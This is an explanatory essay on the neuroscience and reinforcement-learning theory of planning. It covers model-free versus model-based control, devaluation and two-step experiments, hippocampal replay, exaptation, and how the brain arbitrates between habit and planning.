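# Did Evolution Assemble Planning from Existing Brain Circuits, and Does Gradient Training Do the Same?

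## What planning requires and what the assembly hypothesis claims

Planning is choosing an action by predicting the outcomes of several candidates and comparing their values. A commuter plans when she pictures rush hour on the main road and on the back streets, then takes the route she expects to be better. Turning left every evening because left has always worked is not planning, even when left is the better turn. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, give nearly the same definition, in which the planner simulates the consequences of possible courses of action and selects the one with the highest expected value.

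A planner needs three parts: a world model, valuation, and selection. The world model is learned knowledge of which states and outcomes follow from which actions. Valuation determines how good a predicted outcome would be. Without it, an animal with a perfect world model would know where every path leads but have no reason to take any of them. Selection uses these valuations to choose one action.

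Mammalian brains have regions that do something like each of these jobs, and the same regions also do more basic work, such as remembering events, finding the way home and learning which smells precede food. The assembly hypothesis is that planning appeared when evolution connected prediction and valuation circuits that already existed for other reasons, rather than through the evolution of a dedicated planning organ. A similar question applies to artificial neural networks trained by gradient descent, a procedure that changes a network's connection strengths in many small steps, each chosen to reduce its error. If such a network comes to plan, did training join parts that had formed for other purposes, or build the whole thing at once?

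### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, provides the two standard accounts of how an animal might value an action. Jensen (2023) derives both in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*.

Model-free control is choice by stored action values learned from past reward, without any prediction of outcomes. Write Q for the stored value of an action in a given situation. Each time the animal takes the action, it corrects the number:

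Q ← Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received. Q′ is the set of stored values for the actions available in the next situation, and max picks the largest of them. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the stored value. The term in brackets is a prediction error, which is what the animal got plus what it can now expect, minus what it had expected before.

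When an animal first runs down a long corridor to food, only the value of the last step rises. On the next run, the step before it gains value because it leads to a situation that now has some value. Over many runs, earlier and earlier steps gain value in the same way, back to the entrance. The animal doesn't need to represent the food at any point. Cheese and water both enter the learning rule as a quantity r, and the animal keeps only a number attached to each action.

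Model-based control is choice by values computed from a learned model of what leads to what:

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) × [U(o) + γ max Q(o, a′)]

The sum runs over every outcome o that might follow action a. P(o | a), which comes from the world model, is the probability that a leads to o. U(o) is what o is worth to the animal now. The last term is the value of the best action a′ available after o, which the animal can find by applying the same formula one step further ahead.

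Looking ahead like this takes a lot of computation. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that K options at each of N successive choices give K to the power N possible sequences; three options at each of twenty steps already make about 3.5 billion. Jensen simulated an agent that had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping off a cliff. The model-based agent learned a good route from less experience than the Q-learner, but needed far more computing time per run. One compromise, called plan-until-habit, searches a few steps ahead and uses stored values in place of the rest of the tree. Those values come from a habit learner, so even at the level of algorithms one system can use another's output.

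### A thirsty rat

Suppose a rat learns a maze with two arms while hungry. The left arm gives food and the right arm gives water, each on nine visits in ten. To a hungry rat, food is worth 10 and water is worth 2. A trial ends when the rat reaches the end of an arm, so there is no next situation and the γ term drops out of both formulas.

The computed value of the left arm is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the right arm's is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. After long training, the stored values settle near the same numbers because repeated updates move each one toward the average reward. The rat goes left under either kind of control, so an observer cannot tell which kind the rat is using.

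Now the rat becomes thirsty. Water is worth 10 to it and food only 1.

| | Hungry, either kind of control | Newly thirsty, model-free | Newly thirsty, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm (food) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Right arm (water) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 9.0 |

Under model-based control, both values change before the rat takes a step, because U has changed while the probabilities have not. Under model-free control, the stored values change only after a visit, so the thirsty rat first walks to the food. With a learning rate of 0.1, a visit on which it finds food lowers the left value to 9 + 0.1 × (1 − 9) = 8.2. If the rat always takes the arm with the higher stored value, it needs about 21 visits at the average payoff before the left value drops below the right and it tries the water. Niv, Joel and Dayan conclude in *A normative perspective on motivation* that habits guide an animal properly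 only in the motivational states in which it acquired them.

Real rats can pass a version of this test. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe two groups of thirsty rats that learned to press a lever, one group for water and the other for a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived both groups of salt, the rats that had worked for the solution pressed more, although the lever no longer delivered anything. They had evidently learned that the liquid was salty at a time when saltiness was of no use to them. (Experimenters can also run the logic backwards and spoil an outcome the animal used to want, a method called outcome devaluation.)

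The real evidence is less clear than this example, which can mislead in both directions. An animal may predict outcomes well and still fail to switch. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses cases in which a change of bodily state alters behaviour only after the animal has tasted the outcome again. In the formula, P is intact but U is out of date.

An animal may also switch at once without planning. *Reward bases* describes a learner that keeps a separate stored value for each kind of need. In the maze it would store "0.9 units of food" for the left arm and "0.9 units of water" for the right, then multiply each by the current need to get the table's last column without simulating anything. The successor representation, which Jensen treats as a middle case between the two kinds of control, also allows an immediate switch. For each state, the animal stores how often it can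 expect to visit every other state later on, and it multiplies those expected visits by what each state is now worth. Such a learner copes with a change of need but does badly when a path closes or when the new reward is somewhere it seldom went under its old habits. People in one sequential choice task adapted more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as one would expect if they relied partly on stored predictions of this kind.

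Experimenters therefore have to rule out a long list of other explanations before they can credit an animal with planning. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* adds to that list the repetition of earlier choices and strategies that rely on working memory.

### The regions and their signals

The hippocampus, a curled strip of tissue inside each temporal lobe, is necessary for remembering events and learning the layout of places. Dolan and Dayan note that people with hippocampal damage also have great difficulty imagining possible futures. The entorhinal cortex lies next to the hippocampus and supplies much of its input.

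Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is at a particular location. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Researchers have not settled why an animal needs both codes. *REMI* (2025), a modelling paper, proposes that place cells link sensory cues to grid patterns, so that a smell or a craving can call up the grid pattern of the goal. A planning network then shifts the grid pattern step by step from the animal's current location to the goal. A single-layer artificial network can do this, but that doesn't show that rats do.

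The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps to hold goals in mind and choose between courses of action. According to Patai and Spiers's (2021) review of navigation in humans, monkeys and rodents, one of its regions, the orbitofrontal cortex, combines a representation of the environment with the value of actions. The word "prefrontal" does not always refer to the same areas in different species. According to *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* (2011), a textbook chapter on brain evolution, one type of frontal cortex exists only in primates, and what rat researchers call prefrontal corresponds to older frontal areas that primates also have.

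The striatum is the main input station of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex. In *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) attribute the learned selection of actions to the basal ganglia. In rats, the outer upper part of the striatum, called the dorsolateral striatum, supports habits, and the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum supports choices that depend on an outcome's current value. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to the whole striatum and to much of the frontal cortex. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that these neurons fire in proportion to a quantity very like the bracket in the model-free formula. They respond to unexpected reward and, after training, to the cue that predicts it. Jensen adds that later experiments have complicated this account, and that some theorists now interpret dopamine as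 a more general error signal that also covers salience and movement.

Research on planning often discusses two patterns of hippocampal activity, the theta rhythm and the sharp-wave ripple. The theta rhythm is a regular oscillation of about eight cycles a second in a moving rat. Within one cycle, place cells or grid cells may fire in a sequence that runs outward from the animal's position, which researchers call a theta sweep. A sharp-wave ripple is a burst of fast activity that lasts about a tenth of a second and occurs during rest and sleep. Ripples often include replay, in which place cells fire again in the order the animal passed their locations, or in reverse order, many times faster than the animal walked.

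The related word "preplay" has two uses. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (2026) applies it to any sequence that runs ahead of the animal's movement. In the older and more contentious use, it refers to firing sequences that reportedly occur before an animal has ever seen the place they later represent.

Researchers decode a burst of firing to find out which location it represents. They record many place cells while the rat runs, and measure how fast each cell fires at each location. Then they apply Bayes' rule to a short window of later activity. For each location, they multiply its prior probability by the probability that the cells would produce the observed spikes if the rat were there, and scale the products so that they add up to one.

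Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second at the choice point and once a second in the left arm, and cell B does the opposite. In a window of 25 milliseconds, B fires once and A is silent. If the two locations were equally likely beforehand, that single spike makes the left arm 20 times as likely as the choice point, a probability of about 95 per cent, even if the rat is sitting at the choice point. *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience* uses windows of this length. The researchers added up the decoded probabilities across all ripples that occurred while rats paused at reward sites, then tested whether spikes in a dopamine region tended to follow windows that represented rewarded places, allowing for a delay of about 84 milliseconds between the two regions.

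A decoder of this kind always returns some location, because the probabilities have to add up to one. So researchers need shuffled data to show that a sequence is more orderly than chance would make it. A well-decoded path to the left arm shows that the firing resembles the firing that occurs when the rat is in that arm, but not that the rat is using that path to decide where to go.

### Exaptation

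The assembly hypothesis belongs to a family of evolutionary explanations that had no agreed name until Gould and Vrba supplied one in *Exaptation* (1982). They kept the word "adaptation" for a feature that natural selection built for its present role. They used "exaptation" for a feature that evolved for another use, or for no use, and that organisms later put to its present use. Their best-known example is the feather. In a common scenario, which they did not claim was true, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm, larger feathers on the arm then helped them catch insects, and the feathered arm was used for flight only later. Similarly, bone may have begun as a store of phosphate and later become a skeleton.

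Selection can still modify an exaptation for its new role. Gould and Vrba expected selection to reshape feathers once they had begun to matter for flight, and called such changes secondary adaptations. Similarly, the hippocampus of a modern rat could have features that serve only planning and still be an exaptation as a whole. The connections between prediction and valuation circuits could also be adaptations for planning, while the circuits they connect are older.

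Their second warning is that present use does not reveal origin. Female spotted hyenas have enlarged genitals, which they display when they greet one another, and the leading researcher on the species inferred that the organs had evolved for greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed that they were by-products of high levels of male hormones and were later put to social use. They conceded that the greeting use might have come first, but objected that nobody had considered the by-product explanation. The warning applies to both sides of the debate about planning. The hippocampus now helps with planning and stores memories, but neither role shows what it first evolved to do.

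### Four claims and a rival

Stated so that evidence can bear on it, the assembly hypothesis comes to four claims.

1. Own uses: prediction circuits and valuation circuits each do work for the animal apart from planning.
2. Separability: an animal can lose or change one of them while the other goes on working.
3. Priority: the circuits are older than planning.
4. Linkage: connecting them adds planning to a system that lacked it.

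The rival view is that prediction and valuation evolved together from the start, as one planning system, because predicting the future was of little use to an animal except to guide its actions. Remembering without making a choice, or valuing something without looking ahead, would then be a secondary use of that system.

*Planning as inference*, by Botvinick and Toussaint, illustrates the rival hypothesis by presenting planning as a single process of probabilistic inference, with no separate modules for forecasting and appraisal. More recently, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, described a theory by Jensen and colleagues in which the prefrontal cortex fills in the future the way the brain fills in a half-hidden object. Given a goal and knowledge of which states tend to follow which, it infers the steps in between. This theory fits the rival hypothesis in having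 one circuit do the whole job, but it also treats planning as a new use for principles that already served perception. Planning could reuse a single mechanism in this way, and if it does, the assembly hypothesis is wrong, because it requires at least two connected parts.

Many recordings and behavioural tests support the claim that the circuits have uses of their own, and the strongest evidence shows them active when the animal has nothing to decide. Kuperwajs and colleagues observe that structures which contribute to associative learning, foraging and navigation also take part in planning, and that simulation occurs during rest and when a reward is received, as well as at the moment of choice. *Awake replay*, a review of the rodent work, finds only marginal evidence that replay in waking animals guides the immediate decision, and better evidence that it supports later learning and marks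 memories for storage. This claim is the easiest of the four to support but the least decisive, because a system that evolved for planning could have picked up other uses afterwards, as the hyenas' organs may have done.

The natural way to test separability is to damage or silence one circuit and see what survives. In the best-known experiments of this type, damage to the dorsomedial striatum makes rats habitual early in training, while damage to the dorsolateral striatum keeps them sensitive to the worth of the outcome even after long training. These results separate planning from habit, but the hypothesis requires predictions and values to be separable within planning itself. Some researchers simply assume that they are. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, a simulation of prey and predators, has the hippocampus supply the animal's location and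 the connections between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex supply an estimate of value.

Recordings do not separate the two parts so cleanly. Dolan and Dayan report that activity in the human ventral striatum, which researchers had tied to model-free prediction errors, also followed errors computed from a world model, and did so more in people whose choices were more model-based. Petrova (2026), in *Hippocampal neurons shift their activity backward in time to anticipate rewards*, reports an experiment in which reward-related signals in the mouse hippocampus occurred earlier as the animals learned a task, until they preceded the reward. If the map already includes information about value, the two parts are not clearly separate, at least in the adult animal. But the assembly hypothesis also requires the parts to exchange signals somewhere, so mixed activity alone cannot refute it. It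 would be a stronger objection if researchers could not find any manipulation that impairs one part and spares the other.

Only comparisons between species can show whether these circuits or planning came first. Such comparisons rely on homology, the relation between structures that two species both inherited from their last common ancestor. *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* traces the dopamine system and the basal ganglia to early vertebrates, some 530 million years ago, and the hippocampus, with somewhat less certainty, to about the same time; the neocortex appeared with the mammals, about 220 million years ago. If planning arose only in mammals and birds, both kinds of circuit came long before it. The rival hypothesis remains possible, though, because the two kinds appeared at roughly the same time and could have worked together from the start in some simpler form of planning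 that left no fossil trace.

Testing linkage requires an experiment on the connection between the parts. Researchers can cut or silence a connection in an animal and leave both ends intact, but a loss of planning would fit either view, since a system that evolved as one piece would also fail when cut in two. A more informative experiment would connect a predictor and a valuer that do not plan and test whether planning appears. Researchers cannot do this with the ancestors of mammals, but they can with artificial networks. They can also train a network without supplying those parts and examine what forms inside it.

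## Behavioural tests that separate planning from habit

In most behavioural tests of planning, the experimenter lets an animal learn, changes one thing that a world model would cover, and watches what the animal does before reward can teach it the new answer. For example, a rat that plans will turn towards water as soon as it is thirsty, while a rat acting from habit will still walk to the food. The two rats differ only in their first few choices after their needs change.

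### Latent learning and detours

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen junctions. One group found food at the end every day and gradually made fewer wrong turns. Another group never found food and improved much less. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. Within a couple of days, these rats were making as few wrong turns as the group fed from the start. Tolman used the term "latent learning" for what they had learned in the first ten days.

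The model-free rule does not easily explain this result. If r is zero for ten days, the stored values stay at zero, and after the first meal only the last turn before the food gains value. But the rats improved along the whole route at once. However, r may not have been exactly zero. Dead ends could be mildly unpleasant and leaving the maze could be a small reward, so the unfed rats may have stored weak preferences that they had little reason to act on until there was food. The successor representation could also explain the result, because it would give a rat good values along the whole route as soon as the rat found the food.

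*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a more recent experiment that shows how fast this kind of learning can be. Mice wandered freely through a branching maze, each making about 2,000 turning decisions an hour. After about ten rewards, they were making correct sequences of turns that amounted to a ten-bit choice, equivalent to picking one of 1,024 equally likely alternatives. Many improved abruptly, from one minute to the next. Such sudden improvement doesn't look like the slow strengthening of single turns, but it is compatible with several ways of using a map.

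Detours are a stricter test because they change which paths are open. In another of Tolman and Honzik's experiments, rats could reach food by a direct path, a short loop or a long loop, and they learned to prefer them in that order. The direct path and the short loop merged shortly before the food. The experimenters then blocked the direct path, either before the merging point, which left the short loop open, or after it, which left only the long loop. A rat that falls back on its next-best stored value takes the short loop in both cases. Most of the rats that met the block on the shared stretch went back and took the long loop. The successor representation adapts poorly when paths close, so it would not have helped them.

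Tolman and Honzik described this as insight, but a fairly simple mechanism can produce the behaviour. In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, a simulated network learns which places are adjacent, activity spreads through those links, and the simulated animal follows the shortest open path. The simulation reproduces the rats' choices. It uses a world model without running through imagined journeys one by one.

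Only the first choice after the block is good evidence of planning, because an animal can also solve a detour by trial and error. All 14 mice in *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* coped with a series of mazes with dead ends and barriers. The mice that explored more early on did better later, and different mice settled on different near-best routes and kept to them. This looks more like trial and error followed by habit than planning with a mental map.

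### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation changes the food's value rather than the layout. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food regardless of what they did. Then, with no lever available, they paired one of the foods with an injection that caused nausea, so that some rats came to reject the earned food and others the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything, those that rejected the earned food pressed less than those that rejected the free food.

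The free food is a control. Both groups had been ill, so neither nausea nor a general loss of appetite can explain why one pressed less than the other. The lever was absent during the illness, so no rat experienced a press followed by a bad pellet, and the stored value of pressing had no occasion to change. The test was run without food for the same reason. If the lever had delivered pellets, one bad pellet would have begun to lower the stored value through ordinary model-free learning, and planning would soon have been indistinguishable from habit. Pressing declines anyway when it no longer produces food, so the evidence is the difference between the groups.

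*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates a version of this procedure in which the food is worth 1 before the poisoning and −1 after it. As with the thirsty rat, only a model-based learner changes its behaviour at once.

Adams also found that rats with much longer training keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want. The usual explanation is that with practice the rat comes to rely on stored values instead of predictions, and these values don't change when the food becomes unappealing. Some theorists think that habits need not involve values, and that the rat repeats what it has often done in the same situation. Either way, the overtrained rat may know that the pellets are bad and refuse to eat them, without that knowledge affecting its pressing.

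Researchers now dispute how reliably overtraining produces habits. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, actions in many experiments never became habitual even after extensive training, including in a classic study in which rats performed two actions for two different foods. The effect is even harder to find in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits through extra practice. Some of these tried to replicate the one earlier experiment that had succeeded, in which volunteers pressed keys for sweets or corn chips on either one day or three. Habits also depend on more than the amount of practice. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats were trained with a lever that slid into the box at the start of each trial. They responded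 to devaluation after one session but had stopped doing so by the sixth, apparently because the lever's arrival was such a strong prompt.

A drop in pressing is stronger evidence than a failure to drop, because the animal must have connected the lever with that particular food. But it need not have predicted what pressing would do. The sight of the lever could remind the rat of the food and disgust it, so that it stays away. To exclude this, experimenters have used a single pole that the rat pushes one way for one food and the other way for another, so it sees the same object for both actions. A learner that stores a separate tally for each food, like the one in *Reward bases*, would still pass. Damage to certain brain regions abolishes the sensitivity to devaluation, which has made the devaluation test useful for locating circuits. However, the test provides few informative choices per animal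 and involves a prediction only one step deep.

### Common and rare transitions

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the two-step task, which gives evidence on nearly every trial. Seventeen participants each did 201 trials. On each trial they first chose between two symbols, here called A and B. Symbol A led to one coloured screen, say pink, 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen 30 per cent of the time. Symbol B did the reverse. On the second screen they chose between two more symbols and either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly throughout, so there was always something to learn.

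Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, and wins. Under model-free control, the win strengthens the choice that preceded it, so the person becomes more likely to choose A again. Under model-based control, the win raises the value of the blue screen, so the person becomes more likely to switch to B, because B leads there more often than A does.

This example simplifies the task by giving each coloured screen only one option. All values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, so a win raises a value to 0.75 and a loss lowers it to 0.25. After the win on blue, the model-based value of A is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and that of B is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The model-free learner in this example updates A directly from the result.

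| After choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Model-based values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition (pink), win | 0.75 and 0.50: repeat A | 0.675 and 0.575: repeat A |
| Rare transition (blue), win | 0.75 and 0.50: repeat A | 0.575 and 0.675: switch to B |
| Common transition (pink), no win | 0.25 and 0.50: switch to B | 0.325 and 0.425: switch to B |
| Rare transition (blue), no win | 0.25 and 0.50: switch to B | 0.425 and 0.325: repeat A |

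A purely model-free chooser therefore responds to winning regardless of the type of transition, whereas for a purely model-based chooser, a rare transition reverses the effect of winning. The volunteers showed signs of both, since winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but by an amount that depended on the transition. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that averaged the two sets of values, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Individuals varied a good deal, and the reversal appeared in 10 of the 17.

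### Habits that look like planning

An animal could behave like a planner in the two-step task just by memorising the four rules in the right-hand column of the table. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a learner that does this. It treats the end of the last trial as a cue, as a rat might treat a light or a tone, and learns by model-free updating which first choice is rewarded after each cue. After a win on pink it chooses A, after a win on blue it chooses B, and after a loss it does the opposite. Rare transitions reverse the effect of winning for this learner, as they do for a planner, but it does not predict where A or B will lead.

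Analysis can detect that learner because only the most recent trial affects its choices, whereas a planner's values reflect many trials. Akam and colleagues' other imitator is harder to detect. It assumes that one of the two screens is currently the good one and infers which from the run of wins and losses. Suppose the good screen gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the bad one on 20 per cent. Starting from even odds, one win on pink makes it 80 per cent likely that pink is good, and a second win makes it about 94 per cent. The learner then applies a fixed rule, choosing A if pink is good and B if blue is. In the simulations it won as many rewards as the planner, and its choices looked almost the same. Fitting both models to the choices distinguished them, but the simulated sessions were 10,000 trials long, and real animals are unlikely to follow either model so exactly.

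This learner has some knowledge of the world's structure, namely that one screen is good at a time, but it does not plan, because it never uses predictions of what each action will bring. Some of the same researchers have since found direct evidence that mice in a two-step task rely on this sort of inference.

Changes to the task can also make model-free learning look like planning. Researchers who adapt the task for animals usually make the good option better and the transitions more reliable, because planning gives little or no advantage in the original version. There, Akam and colleagues' best planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and their best simple model-free learner on 55.8 per cent. In their simplified version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent, but the model-free learner also showed the planner's pattern in the standard analysis. When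 it chose correctly, it tended to already have a strong preference for that option, so it was likely to repeat the choice. Correct choices also more often led to a common transition with a win or a rare transition without one. Adding a term for repeating correct choices to the analysis removed the false planning pattern. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that small design changes can make purely model-free agents look like planners.

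Akam and colleagues did not think their objection overturned most of the results from people. The imitators need long experience to learn their rule, and human volunteers usually do about 200 trials after the experimenter has explained the task. Animals train for weeks, so they may have time to learn such a rule. Experimenters can prevent this by reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A, which used to lead mostly to pink, now leads mostly to blue. The fixed rule "if pink is good, choose A" then fails, while a planner only has to update its model. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* includes such reversals in a mouse version of the task.

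### How much depends on the instructions

The opposite objection is that people plan more than the two-step task suggests. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came upon it by accident. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they describe an experiment in which volunteers sometimes became less likely to repeat a choice after a win, in a way that neither kind of control predicts. Feher da Silva and Hare concluded that people had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story that explained the rare transitions, with magic carpets in one version and spaceships in another.

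With the stories, the signs of model-free control almost vanished. Feher da Silva and Hare's 2018 poster, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gives the median weight on model-based values as 0.76 for the carpet story and 0.79 for the spaceship story, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. They also simulated planners with mistaken beliefs. One wrongly believed that choosing a particular first symbol halved its chances of winning afterwards. It made every choice by looking ahead in its faulty model, but the standard analysis classified it as a mixture of planning and habit. The 2020 paper of the same title concludes that a simple division into model-free and model-based learning is inadequate to explain what people do.

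That result may be overstated. The two story groups had 45 people in total. A later attempt to repeat the carpet experiment, with 59 people and the same instructions, found a mixture again, and excluding participants who had misunderstood something barely changed the result.

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, instead told people nothing about how the task worked. In the first session of 300 trials, their 67 healthy volunteers showed clear effects of winning and no detectable sign of planning. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 were measurably model-based. Explaining the task then raised model-based control sharply. The ordinary models fitted the uninstructed choices better than three kinds of model that assumed people were planning from false beliefs about the task. So model-free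 control in people is probably real, and common where they have to work out the structure for themselves, but how much of it any one experiment finds depends as much on the instructions as on the brain.

In the first session of this experiment, people pressed the key on the second screen about 115 milliseconds faster after a common transition than after a rare one. They had learned which screen to expect and were preparing to respond to it, but their choices showed no use of that knowledge. Predicting what would follow an action therefore sped up their responses before it entered any comparison of values. This bears directly on the assembly hypothesis because it suggests that prediction has uses of its own, though reaction times don't show whether the same prediction later guides choice.

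### Mice in changing mazes

Navigation tasks avoid some of these problems because a large maze can require a new route on every trial. Dolan and Dayan describe a task by Simon and Daw in which volunteers crossed a set of rooms joined by one-way doors. At every step, each door had a small chance of changing direction. Dolan and Dayan report that model-based control fitted the volunteers' routes better than model-free control did.

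In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Michael Pereira and colleagues built a comparable apparatus for mice, a six-by-six grid of small towers about a metre across, with removable walkways between them. On each trial, a light comes on at a randomly chosen tower. The mouse goes there, pokes its nose into a port and gets a drop of water, and soon another tower lights up. Eight mice were in a pilot and another eight in the main experiment. Together they made 59,651 journeys with 282,855 choice points.

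A mouse can't rely on a fixed route, because the start and the goal keep changing. But it could do quite well by always heading towards the light, which the researchers call vector navigation. To distinguish this from knowledge of the walkways, they needed mazes where the shortest path often starts by leading away from the goal. They generated 170,000 random mazes and scored each by how often the two strategies disagreed. The highest-scoring mazes were mostly one long corridor folded into the square, where the mouse only has to choose which way to go along it. So they used one maze of that type and another with less disagreement but a more varied layout.

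The mice in the main experiment navigated four layouts: a fully connected grid, a hand-designed maze, and the two selected mazes. The researchers analysed choices where the straight line and the shortest path led in different directions. They counted only the first visit to a tower on each journey, so that correcting a mistake did not count as a success. On the hand-designed maze, the mice were slightly above chance on the first day and much better on the second. On both selected mazes, they were well above chance on the first day.

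The researchers also fitted a model to every step. For each direction the mouse could take, it adds up three terms:

preference = β₁ × (straight-line distance saved) + β₂ × (path distance saved) + β₃ × (1 unless the move is a U-turn)

A mouse is more likely to take a direction with a higher total. All three weights were positive. The weight on path distance was much larger than the weight on straight-line distance, and it grew as a mouse gained experience of a maze. The mice were somewhat drawn towards the light but mostly followed the walkways.

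These results rule out a fixed habit and model-free learning that attaches one set of values to each tower, because the right direction from a tower depends on where the light is. A model-free learner could still succeed by storing separate values for every combination of tower and goal, of which there are 1,260 with 36 towers. But what it learned about one goal wouldn't help with another, and much of it would become wrong when the walkways moved. Pereira and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely given how quickly the mice learned, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

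They are similarly careful about what the mice do instead. A mouse might simulate several routes from its tower and pick the shortest. Or it might have stored how far apart the towers are along the walkways, and step to whichever neighbour is nearer the light. Both mice would know the structure of the maze and make the same choices, but only the one that simulates routes would predict outcomes when choosing. Claims that ravens and other species plan face the same difficulty.

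Behaviour can sometimes hint at when an animal is weighing its options, as when a rat stops at a junction and looks back and forth, which researchers call vicarious trial and error. But behaviour cannot identify which cells are active during the pause. Even if tests ruled out every simpler strategy and showed that a mouse planned its route, its path would be the same whether it used one planning circuit or a map and a valuation circuit that exchange signals. The path also would not show whether the map also stores memories of past journeys.

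## How the brain divides control between habit and planning

A brain that can act on both stored and computed values needs a way to settle which one determines a choice when they conflict, which researchers call arbitration. Fitting a model to the two-step task gives each volunteer one average weight for the balance between habit and planning, but that balance changes over time. Rats that respond to devaluation early in training often stop doing so later, and people make more model-free choices when they have to do a second demanding task at the same time. Theories of arbitration try to explain these shifts, and researchers have tested the theories mostly by fitting models to choices and by imaging human brains.

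### Acting on the more certain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain has two systems for estimating the value of an action and uses whichever estimate is more certain. In their model, a model-based system (here "the planner") and a model-free system ("the habit system") each produce a probability distribution over the values an action could have. The variance of that distribution measures the system's uncertainty. For each action, the animal uses the estimate with the smaller variance, even if the other estimate is higher.

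Uncertainty in this sense differs from risk. A lever that pays out half the time is risky, but an animal that has learned that the odds are exactly one half is not uncertain about the lever's value.

The two systems make errors for different reasons. The planner makes better use of limited experience, because a discovery about the food reaches the habit system's stored values only one step at a time. But the planner has limited time and memory, so it must skip some possible futures. Daw and colleagues model the resulting errors as noise that builds up with every step of the search, while looking up a stored value adds hardly any. Neither system ever becomes completely certain, because the simulated animal assumes the world may change and so gives older observations less weight.

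Suppose a rat must press a lever and then put its nose into a food magazine, the recess where the pellets arrive. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, and entering the magazine is one. The variances below are invented and assume search noise of 0.003 per step.

| Action and amount of training | Planner's variance (limited experience + search noise) | Habit system's variance | Estimate the rat uses |
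|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, after 10 rewards | 0.020 + 0.006 = 0.026 | 0.045 | Planner's |
| Lever press, after 100 rewards | 0.003 + 0.006 = 0.009 | 0.007 | Habit system's |
| Magazine entry, after 100 rewards | 0.003 + 0.003 = 0.006 | 0.007 | Planner's |
| Lever press, after 100 rewards, with two actions for two foods | 0.005 + 0.006 = 0.011 | 0.014 | Planner's |

Suppose the habit and planning systems both value pressing at 0.8. The experimenter then makes the food repellent, which lowers the planning system's value to 0.1 but leaves the habit system's value unchanged. If the rat had earned 10 rewards before the change, it acts on the planning system's value and mostly stops pressing. If it had earned 100, it acts on the habit system's value and keeps pressing, even though the planning system's value is correct.

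The model also accounts for two exceptions to the rule that long training produces habits. Heavily trained rats still visited the food magazine less when the food had lost its value, and rats that had learned two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation. In the model, the magazine visit stays under the planner's control because planning it takes only one step of search. With two actions, the rat has less experience of each, which hurts the habit system more than the planner because the habit system needs more data. The evidence about the magazine is thin, though, because the difference was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled the normal rats with two groups that had brain damage.

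Daw and colleagues tried to reproduce the pattern of results, not the exact rates of pressing. In their model, control shifts to habit only because the planner's search is noisy. Without that noise, the planner would be the more certain system throughout. They assumed the noise and did not measure it in rats.

Daw and colleagues also made a testable prediction about animals that respond to a change in a food's value only after tasting it again. The usual explanation is that the planner's value for the food is out of date until then. They suggest instead that this value is already right, and that tasting the food reduces the planner's uncertainty enough for it to take over from habit. If so, a rat with a damaged habit system should change its behaviour without tasting the food first, whereas the usual explanation predicts that it would still need to taste it.

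### When planning is worth its cost

In this model both systems work out their values on every trial, so an animal saves no time by acting from habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* criticises the model for this and proposes one in which the animal starts with its stored values and deliberates only if doing so is likely to be worth the time.

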